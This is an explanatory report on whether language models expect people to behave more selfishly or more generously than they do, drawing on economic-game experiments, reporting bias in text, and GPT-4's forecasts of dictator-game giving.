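# Do language models expect people to behave worse than they do?

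## What a cynical expectation is and how it can be measured

Large language models, which most people know as chatbots, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers and companies also use them for work that depends on a view of human nature, such as forecasting how participants in an experiment will behave, filling in surveys in place of respondents, or bargaining with customers. Models can do this work badly in many ways. This report is about whether they tend to expect people to behave worse than people really do.

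One answer is that they do, and that their picture of people is too cynical. The opposite answer is that models expect people to be kinder than they are. A different view locates the mistake in reasoning more than in character: models expect people to calculate, and so predict the selfish move wherever the selfish move pays. Finally, there may be no single expectation to find, because the answer changes with the model, the wording and the situation. (To say that a model "expects" something is shorthand for the answers it puts out. Nothing turns on whether it has beliefs as a person does.)

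### Priors, and three ways to think badly of people

A prior is an estimate that someone holds before seeing any evidence about the case at hand. Everyone who deals with strangers needs one. Suppose that 60% of strangers would keep a certain promise, and that one stranger then does something twice as likely to come from a promise-keeper as from a promise-breaker. An observer who started at 60% should move to 75%, while one who started at 30% should move to only 46%. The second observer would still expect a broken promise, despite reasoning correctly from the same evidence. Their estimates would converge with enough evidence, but a single encounter rarely provides it.

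A cynical prior is an expectation that people are more selfish, dishonest or hostile than they are, held before seeing any evidence about the particular person. It is judged against how people actually behave, rather than how they should. Predicting that a stranger will give away about a quarter of a windfall is not cynical, because that is close to what people give in many experiments. Expecting the worst of someone who has already cheated nine times is not cynical either, because that expectation is based on evidence about that person.

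Selfishness, dishonesty and hostility need separate tests. A person can keep a whole windfall without lying, or lie about liking an ugly present without gaining much. Hostility differs from both, since a hostile person will pay to see someone else worse off. A model could accurately predict how much money people give away and still mistake too many true statements for lies or see malice in an accident. Most of the careful measurement is of selfishness, which economists have been quantifying for four decades.

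### The games and what people do in them

They did so with small games played for real money, which measure prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others at some cost to oneself. Each game has a textbook solution for players who care only about their own earnings. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can earn more by changing only their own choice.

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 experimental treatments from 131 papers and found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the sum on average, though roughly 36% of them gave nothing.

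In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the division, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer the smallest amount possible. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. These offers are higher than gifts in the dictator game, but they are a poor measure of kindness, because a proposer may offer 40% out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will reject 20%.

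In the trust game, the first player decides how much money to send to the second, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back. Theory again predicts that the second player will return nothing and that the first will therefore send nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first players sent half of their money and second players returned 37% of what they had available.

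Researchers use different denominators to calculate the percentage returned. In *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), both players started with 10 units. If the first player sent 5 units, the second player then held 25. Second players returned 37% of that, or a little over 9 units, so the first player gained by sending the 5. The same return is about 185% of the amount sent. Anyone who compares a model's forecast with such a figure has to know which denominator the forecast uses.

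The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Kovacs and colleagues' version, four players had 10 units each. Each unit put into a joint project grew to 1.6 units, which all four shared equally, so the contributor got back only 0.4 units. If all four contributed everything, each would end with 16 units, but a player who kept all 10 units while the others contributed everything would end with 22. In hundreds of experiments with similar games, people start by contributing 40 to 50% of their money and contribute less in later rounds.

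The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran one version in which two cooperators earned 500 points each and two defectors earned 200 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned 600 and left the other with 90. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (600 against 500, or 200 against 90), yet 49% of students cooperated.

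That 49% was the highest rate among the eight versions that the students played. The lowest was 28%, in a version where defecting paid more and cooperating gained the pair less. Workers on an online platform cooperated 40 to 60% of the time in the same eight games, and 47 to 64% of the time when Gächter and colleagues had each worker play only one. Studies disagree about which feature of the payoffs drives the variation. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) reviewed 96 studies and found that in one-shot games, the risk of cooperating while the other player defects explained it best. When Gächter and colleagues restricted Mengel's data to games in which mutual cooperation yields the largest joint total, that effect faded, and in their own experiments the gain from mutual cooperation was the most reliable influence. Because there is no single human cooperation rate, a model's forecast needs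 to be compared with the choices of people who faced the same payoffs.

The games also differ in how well they distinguish the rival views. In the dictator game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, a model that expects people to be greedy and one that expects them to be good calculators will both predict too little giving. Rejections in the ultimatum game can distinguish the two. A calculating responder accepts any positive offer, so a model that expects calculation will predict too few rejections, while one that expects spite will predict too many.

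### How good the benchmark is

All of this assumes that laboratory results show how people really behave. People often doubt this because the stakes are small, most participants are students, and the players are anonymous strangers who will never meet again. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

Small stakes seem to matter least. The median sum in Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection was 10 dollars, but some experimenters used amounts that were large by local standards. The largest was about 18% of a country's yearly income per head, and going from the smallest sum to the largest lowered the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Hypothetical stakes may also be good enough for some purposes. In *Altruism by age and social proximity*, Long and Krause (2017) asked a representative sample of Americans to divide hypothetical lottery tickets. The average gift was 27.7%,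 almost the same as Engel's figure, though this is partly luck because the recipients ranged from close family to strangers.

The evidence on students is mixed. In Engel's regression, students gave about 10 percentage points less than other people. In Gächter and colleagues' study, students cooperated in an average of 2.96 of eight games, and online workers in 3.91. But a large review of American experiments on cooperation found no difference between students and others. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States* compares 626 student samples with 34 others, and also reports no difference in cooperation between real and hypothetical payment. However, 34 samples are few, and the review covered young adults, so it provides little evidence about middle-aged people. The benchmark also depends on the year. In the same review, cooperation rose from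 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017, while many Americans believed that their society was growing less trusting, as Walters (2022) reported in *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

Anonymity removes reputation, gratitude and the prospect of meeting again, all of which keep people decent in ordinary life. But the experimenter may still be watching. When some experiments in the 1990s hid each choice from the experimenter as well, giving fell by about half, though Engel found no clear effect of this procedure across the whole literature. Other details of the set-up can matter more. In Engel's regression, dictators who had earned their money gave 17 points less than those who had been given it. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined his analysis in 2014 and found it robust, with one important exception. They found that an option to take money from the other player reduces giving, whereas Engel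 had reported no significant effect.

Results from human players vary enough between studies that the same prediction can look too generous against one and too cynical against another. Kovacs and colleagues tested 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of six countries, and players in the dictator game gave away 43%, far more than Engel's average of 28.3%. Most earlier studies used students, and these participants had already played a trust game and a public goods game, which may have made them more cooperative. A model that predicts 35% is almost 7 points too generous by Engel's average and 8 points too cynical by the newer result. Trust game results vary as much. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that players sent 29% of their money in one experiment and 38% in another, while the original trust game study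 found 51.6%. An error of 5 or 10 points against a pooled average is therefore weak evidence that a model is too cynical or too generous. Differences between studies are less likely to explain an error of 30 points, or a gap between a model and people who read the same instructions.

### Three ways to ask, and two kinds of model

Researchers can question a language model about the dictator game in three ways. In prediction, the model estimates how much of 10 dollars a typical participant will give away. In simulation, it answers as if it were a person, often one with a described background, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who has just received 10 dollars. Researchers call a set of such answers a silicon sample. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists this use of models in place of human subjects among the early applications in economics.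 In own play, the model itself has the 10 dollars and chooses how much to give away.

Only prediction measures the expectation directly. Simulation comes close if the average over many simulated people is compared with real people. A model's own play is a poor guide to what it expects of people, because it could give away half of its own money and still forecast that people keep nearly all of theirs. The same is true of human choices. Kovacs and colleagues asked their participants how much they expected to get back in the trust game. The answers accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much people sent, while the same people's generosity in the dictator game accounted for over 12%. Among Gächter and colleagues' students, cooperation and the belief that the other player would cooperate had a correlation of 0.48, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model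 that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may "expect" the other player to defect, or it may defect because that has the higher payoff.

It also matters which kind of model is answering. A base model is trained only to predict text. It has no role as an assistant, and researchers usually question it by writing the start of a document and letting the model continue. An aligned model, such as a familiar chatbot, is a base model trained further on examples and human preferences so that it acts as a helpful assistant. If a base model is cynical, the cynicism probably comes from the text it learned from. An aligned model's answers may also reflect its later training, which could make them less cynical, for instance by favouring a flattering picture of people, or more cynical, for instance by favouring textbook answers about rational players.

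### Signed error

The measure that fits the question is simple. Take the rate of prosocial behaviour that the model predicts and subtract the rate that researchers observed:

$$e = \text{predicted rate} - \text{observed rate}$$

This is the signed error, which is negative when an expectation is cynical and positive when it is over-generous. For example, Kovacs and colleagues' human participants expected 9 units back on average after sending 5, and second players returned about 9.25. The participants' expectations were only very slightly cynical, with a signed error of about −0.25 units, or 1% of the money the second player held.

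Many researchers who compare models with people report the correlation between predicted and actual behavior, but correlation cannot detect cynicism. Suppose that people cooperate at rates of 50, 60 and 70% in three games, and that a model predicts 30, 40 and 50%. The correlation is perfect, yet each prediction is 20 points too low. Computing a correlation involves subtracting each series' average from its values, which removes any constant bias. A high correlation therefore shows that the model ranks situations well by how much cooperation they bring out, which it could do even if its predictions were too high or too low overall.

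The table sets these predictions beside two other invented models, each facing the same real rates of 50, 60 and 70%.

| Predicted rates (%) | Correlation with real rates | Signed error in each game | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | +1 | −20, −20, −20 | −20 |
| 70, 60, 50 | −1 | +20, 0, −20 | 0 |
| 50, 52, 54 | +1 | 0, −8, −16 | −8 |

The model that predicts 70, 60 and 50% gets the order of the games backwards, yet its average error is zero because the errors cancel, which is a good reason to report signed errors for each game. The model that predicts 50, 52 and 54% stays near the middle, as a cautious guesser might. This caution looks like cynicism because people in these games cooperate at least half the time, but it would look like generosity if the real rates were 30 or 40%. A negative error in one very cooperative game is therefore weak evidence of a cynical prior.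 A convincing case needs errors that stay negative both where people behave badly and where they behave well.

The usual accuracy scores do not measure cynicism either. Machine learning researchers rate predictions with what Liang describes as a loss function, a rule that assigns an amount of error to each pair of prediction and outcome. Common choices, such as the squared difference, discard the sign of the error, which shows whether a prediction was too high or too low. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. It is 400 for the predictions of 30, 40 and 50%, all of which comes from the mean signed error. For 70, 60 and 50% it is about 267, which comes entirely from the variance. The two scores show which model is less accurate, but not which one underestimates how well people behave.

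Signed error can also miss a wrong distribution when the mean is correct. Among Kovacs and colleagues' dictators, 9% gave nothing, 51% gave exactly half and 8% gave everything, with a mean of 43%. A model could match that mean by having every simulated person give 43%, which would be an odd amount for anyone to choose, or by having 43% of them give everything and 57% give nothing. The signed error is zero in both cases, but the second population is a deeply cynical picture of the majority, because the share who give nothing is about six times that in the real sample.

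Comparing the shares of people who make each choice catches this, at least within one game. Catching it across games requires tracking each person's choices. In Gächter and colleagues' study, students cooperated 37% of the time overall, but 25% defected in all eight games, 8% cooperated in all eight, and the other 67% switched as the payoffs changed. A silicon sample in which 37% always cooperated and 63% always defected would match the overall rate exactly, even though nobody in it responded to the payoffs.

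## The case that written text teaches models to expect the worst

Language models may expect the worst of people because they learn about them through text, which is full of murder, fraud and betrayal because people like to read about them. A model that learns how often things happen from how often people write about them will expect more selfishness, dishonesty and hostility than there really is. Writers may also think too badly of other people, in which case the model learns that opinion too.

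The effect could be large. Suppose that a share $p$ of people behave badly in some situation, and that writers mention each case of bad behaviour $r$ times as often as each case of good behaviour. The share of bad cases in the text is then

$$q = \frac{rp}{rp + (1 - p)}$$

If 10% of people behave badly and each bad case gets ten times as much attention as each good one ($r = 10$), 53% of the cases in the text are bad. A reader who took the text at face value would predict good behaviour 47% of the time when the real rate is 90%, an error of −43 points. The argument depends on two assumptions, that $r$ is well above 1 for selfish, dishonest and hostile behaviour and that models take the text at face value. Both are less safe than they sound.

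### What people write about

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The text described people as late about 15 times as often as on time. Gordon and Van Durme argue that speakers leave out what their listeners already know and choose what will interest them.

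Reporting bias should make text exaggerate good behavior as well as bad, because unusual kindness is also worth writing about. Newspapers report on a stranger who donates a kidney, but not on the hundreds of people who walked past a beggar that morning. In the same counts, "laughed" appears over a million more times than "murdered", and "won the race" appears six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. The case for the cynical view therefore needs a further reason to think that text exaggerates bad behavior more than good.

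News coverage overrepresents violent deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States with the coverage they got in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the year studied, the ratio was over 18,000. The skew was nearly the same in all three outlets despite their different politics, so a model could not correct it by reading both sides. But the study covers only causes of death, so it doesn't show that news also misrepresents how often people share, cooperate or keep promises.

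Readers' tastes also favour negative text, though only slightly. The website Upworthy used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Despite this incentive, the headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%).

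Ordinary language also leans positive. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2015) had native speakers rate how pleasant they found thousands of the most common words in ten languages, drawn from sources such as books, newspapers, tweets and film subtitles. In every language, pleasant words outnumbered unpleasant ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that text is mostly about misery, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because a sentence can describe bad behaviour in mostly pleasant words, as in "He promised to love her and took her savings".

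Social media adds a different distortion because a few people write so much of it. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) drew on data showing that 3.1% of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. A comment counted as severely toxic if software estimated that nine in ten people would find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, toxic or not. A model trained on comments therefore gets about eleven times as much text from them as it would if every account wrote the same amount. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, which compared several platforms, also found that extremely toxic users are rare.

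Two details weaken the Reddit figure. Someone who posts thousands of comments has many chances to lose their temper, so some of these accounts may have been counted mainly because their owners post a lot. The 3.1% also depends on a strict definition of toxicity. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to include comments that half of people would find severely toxic, the share of accounts rose to 33.1%.

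Text very probably exaggerates violence and open hostility. It is much less clear whether text also exaggerates everyday selfishness, which the economic games measure, because nobody in this literature has compared how often people write about keeping a windfall with how often they keep one.

### What people believe about one another

Writers often don't know how other people behave, so they can't be relied on to correct for a skewed choice of subject. In three studies, Lee and colleagues asked 1,090 Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was 41%, which is too high by any of the definitions above. In one study, participants first sorted sample comments into toxic and harmless and did it well, but only eight of the 185 avoided overestimating the share of toxic accounts. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false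 news, while the study they had read about found 8.5%.

In the first study, participants guessed that the toxic accounts produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the real 33%. They knew roughly how much these people write but greatly overestimated how many of them there are. A model that learned from comments without keeping track of who wrote them would make the same mistake. Cynicism may not explain all of the error, however. Lee and colleagues point out that people overestimate small groups of all kinds because they pull their guesses towards the middle, like the cautious guesser in the earlier table of invented models.

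People also misdescribe their own motives. In 1999 the psychologist Dale Miller argued that self-interest is a social norm as well as a motive. He thought people assume that others act for their own gain, so they feel odd giving any other reason. Someone who volunteers at a hospital may explain that it gets them out of the house. If Miller is right, the written record understates kindness even where it reports kind acts correctly, because people write down selfish motives for them.

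The best-known test of what people expect from each other used lost wallets. In 2013 Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal ran a pilot in Finland. Scientific American reported that a student posing as a tourist took wallets to civic institutions, said he had found them and asked the staff to deal with them. *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn and colleagues, 2019) describes the full experiment, in which researchers turned in more than 17,000 wallets at public and private institutions in 40 countries, varied the amount of money inside, and recorded whether the recipient contacted the owner.

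People were more likely to report a wallet when it held more money, even though they had more to gain by keeping it. According to the University of Michigan, recipients reported 40% of wallets without money and 51% of wallets with a small sum, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. The rate for a large sum ($94.15) was 72%, but this figure comes from only three countries and is not comparable with the worldwide 51%. Within those three countries, according to The Economist, the rate was about ten percentage points higher for the large sum than for the small one.

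Most of the 299 Americans whom Cohn's team surveyed wrongly predicted that people would be more likely to keep a wallet the more money it held. Economists also failed to predict the result. "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish," Cohn said in a statement from the University of Zurich. He and his colleagues think that recipients cared about the owner and disliked seeing themselves as thieves, and that both feelings grow with the sum. *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the finding intuitive but notes that this is easy to say afterwards.

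The forecasts were wrong about the effect of temptation, which is a narrower mistake than Cohn's remark suggests. Someone who predicted that people would report 70% of empty wallets and 60% of those with a little money would get the direction of the effect wrong and still overestimate both rates. Recipients reported only 40% of the empty wallets, presumably because contacting a stranger is a nuisance. They were also employees who had just accepted the wallet from someone in person, so the study is weaker evidence about a person who finds one on the street with nobody around.

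People's views of each other can also be informative. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues compared the wallet results with surveys that ask, for example, whether most people can be trusted. People reported lost wallets more often in countries with more trusting survey answers. This correlation could hold even if people in every country underestimated each other's honesty. But when Kovacs and colleagues asked players in their trust game how much they expected back, the average answer was almost exactly right. People seem to be most cynical about large, vague groups, such as Reddit users or society as a whole, and more accurate about a particular partner in a game whose rules they have just read.

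This affects what models learn from text, because people's judgment is worst in general remarks about human nature, which are common in writing. Careful estimates of what one stranger will do with 15 units are rare outside economics journals.

### Whether models copy the frequencies

The most direct evidence that models reproduce the skew comes from an old paper, Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). It had three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, complete phrases such as "The person is", and compared their scores for various actions with real frequencies, calculated from American statistics, and with raw word counts from the web. BERT's top completion for "The person is" was "killed", at 7.5%. RoBERTa, trained on web pages, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested, while BERT overestimated how often they die, perhaps because it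 was trained on Wikipedia, where many of the people described are dead.

The models matched real frequencies somewhat less closely than simple word counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Raw word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each. The models improved on the counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. They also tended to produce dramatic events when they continued a story. In one continuation from GPT-2, a man turned on a tap and his blood sprayed everywhere. In others, a parking ticket led to an arrest.

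BERT was filling a gap in a sentence, so these completions may not reflect expectations about people. Hardly anyone writes "the person is breathing", and a model that predicts "killed" may be right about the sentence without estimating the murder rate. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that such scores are not frequencies, although researchers often use them as a stand-in for how plausible something is according to a model.

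Larger models did better, at least with colours. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" in books, because they rarely need to mention that a banana is yellow, and RoBERTa completed a sentence about the colour of most bananas with "green". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models about the colours of 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often with the object's name in books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time, and RoBERTa was right 42.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%.

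The correlation between PaLM's answers and the word counts also fell slightly as the model grew, from 0.62 in the smallest version to 0.60 in the largest, while the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Without worked examples, the largest PaLM got only 53.0% of the single-colour objects right. Its training text was the same with or without the examples, so it had learned more about colours than its answers without them showed. One cynical answer from a model is therefore poor evidence of what it learned from its training text.

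Colours are an easy case because everyone agrees about what colour bananas are, and no norm makes people misreport it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) examines something closer to behaviour, which is how well models distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Models do this less well than they rule out impossible events, and the paper suggests reporting bias as one reason, since text hardly ever describes impossible events but often describes unlikely ones. It also notes that people who rely on language alone have similar trouble. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

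### What survives when a model retells a story

Other researchers have looked at whether models disproportionately keep negative details when they retell something. The method comes from psychology and works like the game of telephone. One participant reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on. Human chains tend to keep bad news and threats and lose blander details.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave stories that psychologists had already used with people to an early version of ChatGPT. Like people, the model kept negative and threatening content better than the alternatives. They concluded that such content is probably widespread in the training data, and warned that models could magnify people's existing bias toward it.

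That would fit the cynical view, but it also has a less worrying explanation. A good summary keeps what the reader needs, and a warning that a product can injure someone is usually more useful than a remark about its colour. Keeping the warning doesn't require believing that injuries are common, just as putting a murder on the front page doesn't require a newspaper editor to overestimate the murder rate.

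Newer results are also less one-sided. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a message along chains of 100 retellings, telling it to share the important parts each time. One study used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each written with a different emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each version 100 times, and a language model judged which emotion the text expressed and rated how positive it was from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

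| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 retellings | Tone at the start | Tone at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 1.21 | 2.05 |
| Anger | 94% | 1.28 | 2.24 |
| Joy | 89% | 7.00 | 6.81 |
| Hope | 32% | 7.00 | 6.75 |
| Disgust | 4% | 1.01 | 4.09 |

Anger and anxiety survived about as well as joy, so being negative neither helped nor hurt a message much. All three negative versions became milder, while the positive ones barely changed. Disgust, the version built on moral condemnation, survived least often, and 61% of those chains ended as messages of hope. A model with a strong preference for the worst in people would be unlikely to lose moral condemnation most often. The survival rates probably overstate how well the emotions were preserved, though, because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option for "none". A faintly irritated message would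 still count as anger.

Retelling can also make text less warm, as another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's studies found. They wrote five posts about a career change that were all positive on balance but differed in intensity, and all five lost warmth when retold. The second most excited post, which had mixed "thrilled" with "terrified", fell from 5.89 to 3.01, slightly more negative than neutral. Retelling in that study mostly moved the text towards flat, moderate prose.

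These chains used one model and one instruction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) better separates a model's tendencies from the effect of its instructions, because it uses identical chains for six models and three kinds of task, from simplifying a text to writing something new. Even so, retelling is an indirect way to study expectations, and none of these experiments had a model estimate how many people would cheat, share or lash out.

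### How a model could learn better from the same text

The chain from skewed text to skewed expectations breaks if a model can work out how skewed the text is. In the formula above, someone who knows both $q$ and $r$ can recover $p$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 53% of the cases in the text are bad and each gets ten times the attention of a good case, this calculation gives back the original 10%. Nothing suggests that models do it explicitly, but text contains a lot of information about $r$. It appears in Our World in Data's article on causes of death, in textbooks on the psychology of news, and in thousands of complaints that newspapers only print bad news.

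Models also learn how text continues in different contexts, rather than a single overall frequency for each behavior. The words that follow "Police said that the man who found the wallet" differ from those that follow "In the experiment, the share of people who returned the wallet was". A model that has learned both patterns can write a lurid crime story and an accurate report of results. On this view, the same model should make more cynical predictions when a prompt reads like fiction than when it reads like a research question.

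Ordinary sentences also hint at what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "he didn't even say thank you" implies that most people do. The early models used such hints poorly. When Shwartz and Choi added "but it didn't" sentences to a test of cause and effect, accuracy usually fell, because the models gave too little weight to the word "not".

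These hints reveal what the writer expected. Writers' expectations about legs and glasses are accurate, so those hints are reliable. But "to my surprise, the landlord returned the whole deposit" implies that landlords usually keep some of it, and the writer may be wrong about landlords. A model could correct for the skew of the news and still inherit the mistaken beliefs of the people who wrote everything else. This is probably the best remaining version of the cynical view. Models' success with colours is not evidence against it, because people already have accurate beliefs about things like the colour of bananas.

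Experiments can correct such beliefs, and their results are also in the text. A model trained on Engel's review of dictator games can predict that people give away about 28% of the money without any view of human nature. A model trained on reports of the lost-wallet experiment can predict that wallets with more money were returned more often, which most people did not guess before 2019. Famous experiments are therefore a poor test of the cynical view, since a model may get them right from memory. New situations with no published answer are a better test.

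Knowing a corrective fact also doesn't guarantee applying it elsewhere. Lee and colleagues told some participants how few accounts post toxic comments. Those participants saw less moral decline in the country than others did, but they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting. The study tested people, not language models, but it suggests that one accurate statistic can leave a gloomy general opinion unchanged.

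### Who holds the view

Different researchers support different parts of this explanation, and most of them were studying something other than selfishness. Gordon and Van Durme argued that text misrepresents the world, but they were writing about programs that extract facts from sentences, years before modern chatbots. Shwartz and Choi argued that language models amplify this skew, but their claim covered rare and newsworthy events of every kind, and the models they tested are now very old. Acerbi and Stubbersfield raised the spread of negative content as a risk. Lee and colleagues, and Cohn's team, showed that people can be too cynical, but drew no conclusion about machines.

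Nobody in this group measured a model's forecast of generous or honest behaviour and found it too low. The full claim that models expect the worst of people is therefore a prediction based on their findings. Even if written text does push models in that direction, later training as an assistant could make the prediction wrong. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found the opposite error in ten models, which attributed less malice to a whistleblower's motives than human readers did.

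## The case that models expect people to be kinder than they are

The evidence that models expect too much kindness from people is more direct than the evidence that they are cynical, because it comes from researchers who asked a model for forecasts and compared them with what people did. Most of it comes from one game and one research group. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, predict the results of 108 dictator game experiments from 12 countries. It usually overestimated how much people gave.

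### What GPT-4 predicted

Capraro and colleagues chose the dictator game because the recipient has no say in the outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, people may defect out of greed or because they fear that the other player will defect, so a wrong forecast could reflect a wrong view of their motives or of their fears. Dictators have no reason to fear the recipient, so a wrong forecast of their behavior can only reflect a wrong view of their motives.

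The researchers took experimental instructions from 38 articles, including unpublished ones, so that the collection would not favour striking results. They gave GPT-4 the instructions for each experiment, asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the country where the experiment took place, and had it estimate how many would make each choice. They deleted the chat after each experiment so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

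Of the 108 experiments, 94 used the standard game, in which the dictator can give away any part of the money. People gave 30.6% on average, close to the 28.3% in Engel's review. GPT-4 predicted 42.4%, about 12 points more than people gave, and its forecast was too high in 74 of the 94 experiments.

For 41 of these experiments, Capraro and colleagues also compared GPT-4's predictions with how many people made each choice. GPT-4 predicted that 22.3% would give nothing, but 34.7% did. It predicted that 21.6% would give everything, but only 8.5% did. The second error affects the average more, because 13 extra people in every hundred giving away all their money would raise average giving by 13 points. GPT-4 also underestimated how many people would split the money equally (15.7% against an actual 25.9%).

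The other 14 experiments changed the rules, and GPT-4's errors were larger there.

| Version of the game | Experiments | Real average | Predicted average | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94 | 30.6% | 42.4% | +12 |
| Give everything or nothing | 6 | 14.1% | 39.3% | +25 |
| Give or take | 8 | −16.7% | 17.6% | +34 |

In the give-or-take version of the dictator game, dictators start with more money than the recipient and can either give some away or take some of the recipient's. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the option to take would make gifts and equal splits rarer, but it still predicted that people would give more than they took on average. In one experiment, where dictators could take up to 5 dollars, the forecast average was +32.0%. The real average was −49.6%, which means that dictators took more than they gave.

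The six all-or-nothing experiments differed only in the verb used in the instructions. Just 5% of dictators handed over the money when the instructions described doing so as "boosting" the other player, but almost 30% did when the instructions described keeping it as "stealing". GPT-4 predicted 37% and 55%. It correctly predicted that "steal" would have the strongest effect, but not that "boost" would have the weakest.

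### One reply worked through

In one of the American experiments, participants could keep as many as they liked of ten 1-dollar bills in an envelope and leave the rest for someone else. GPT-4 predicted that, of 1,000 people, 200 would leave nothing, 300 less than half, 350 half, 100 more than half and 50 everything.

A band such as "less than half" covers gifts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars. Capraro and colleagues spread the people in each band evenly over the choices in it, so those 300 people give 25% on average, and the 100 who leave more than half give 75%. The predicted average is

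$$\frac{200 \times 0 + 300 \times 25 + 350 \times 50 + 100 \times 75 + 50 \times 100}{1000} = 37.5\%$$

That looks generous beside Engel's 28.3%, but the people in this experiment left 44.9%, so the forecast was about 7 points too low. (The appendix lists 43.2% as GPT-4's prediction for the experiment, which this reply does not produce. That figure is also slightly too low.)

GPT-4 also underestimated people's generosity in the only other complete reply the paper prints, about dividing 16 euros in Finland. Its forecast works out to an average gift of 30%, while the actual average was at least 33.5% in all four versions of the Finnish experiment. Both replies are exceptions to the general pattern, so a single forecast reveals little about it.

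### Almost the same guess for every experiment

GPT-4 was poor at predicting which experiments would lead people to give more. Its predictions for the standard games have a correlation of about zero with the average giving listed in the appendix. In two of the Finnish versions, for example, people gave 33.5% and 34.9%, but GPT-4 predicted 57.1% and 31.0%. Some of this mismatch is probably noise. Capraro and colleagues averaged eight replies for each of the all-or-nothing games "to enhance precision", which suggests that they used only one for each of the others.

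GPT-4's forecasts for the standard games were therefore scattered around 43% whatever people did. This is too generous on average because people usually give less. But in the 14 standard experiments where people gave at least 40%, the average forecast was 46% and the average gift was 45%. If GPT-4 had a general expectation that people are more generous than they are, it should have overestimated giving in these experiments too, but it was off by only about one percentage point on average. Cautious guesses near the middle would produce much the same pattern, although caution would not easily explain why GPT-4 expected a fifth of people to give away everything.

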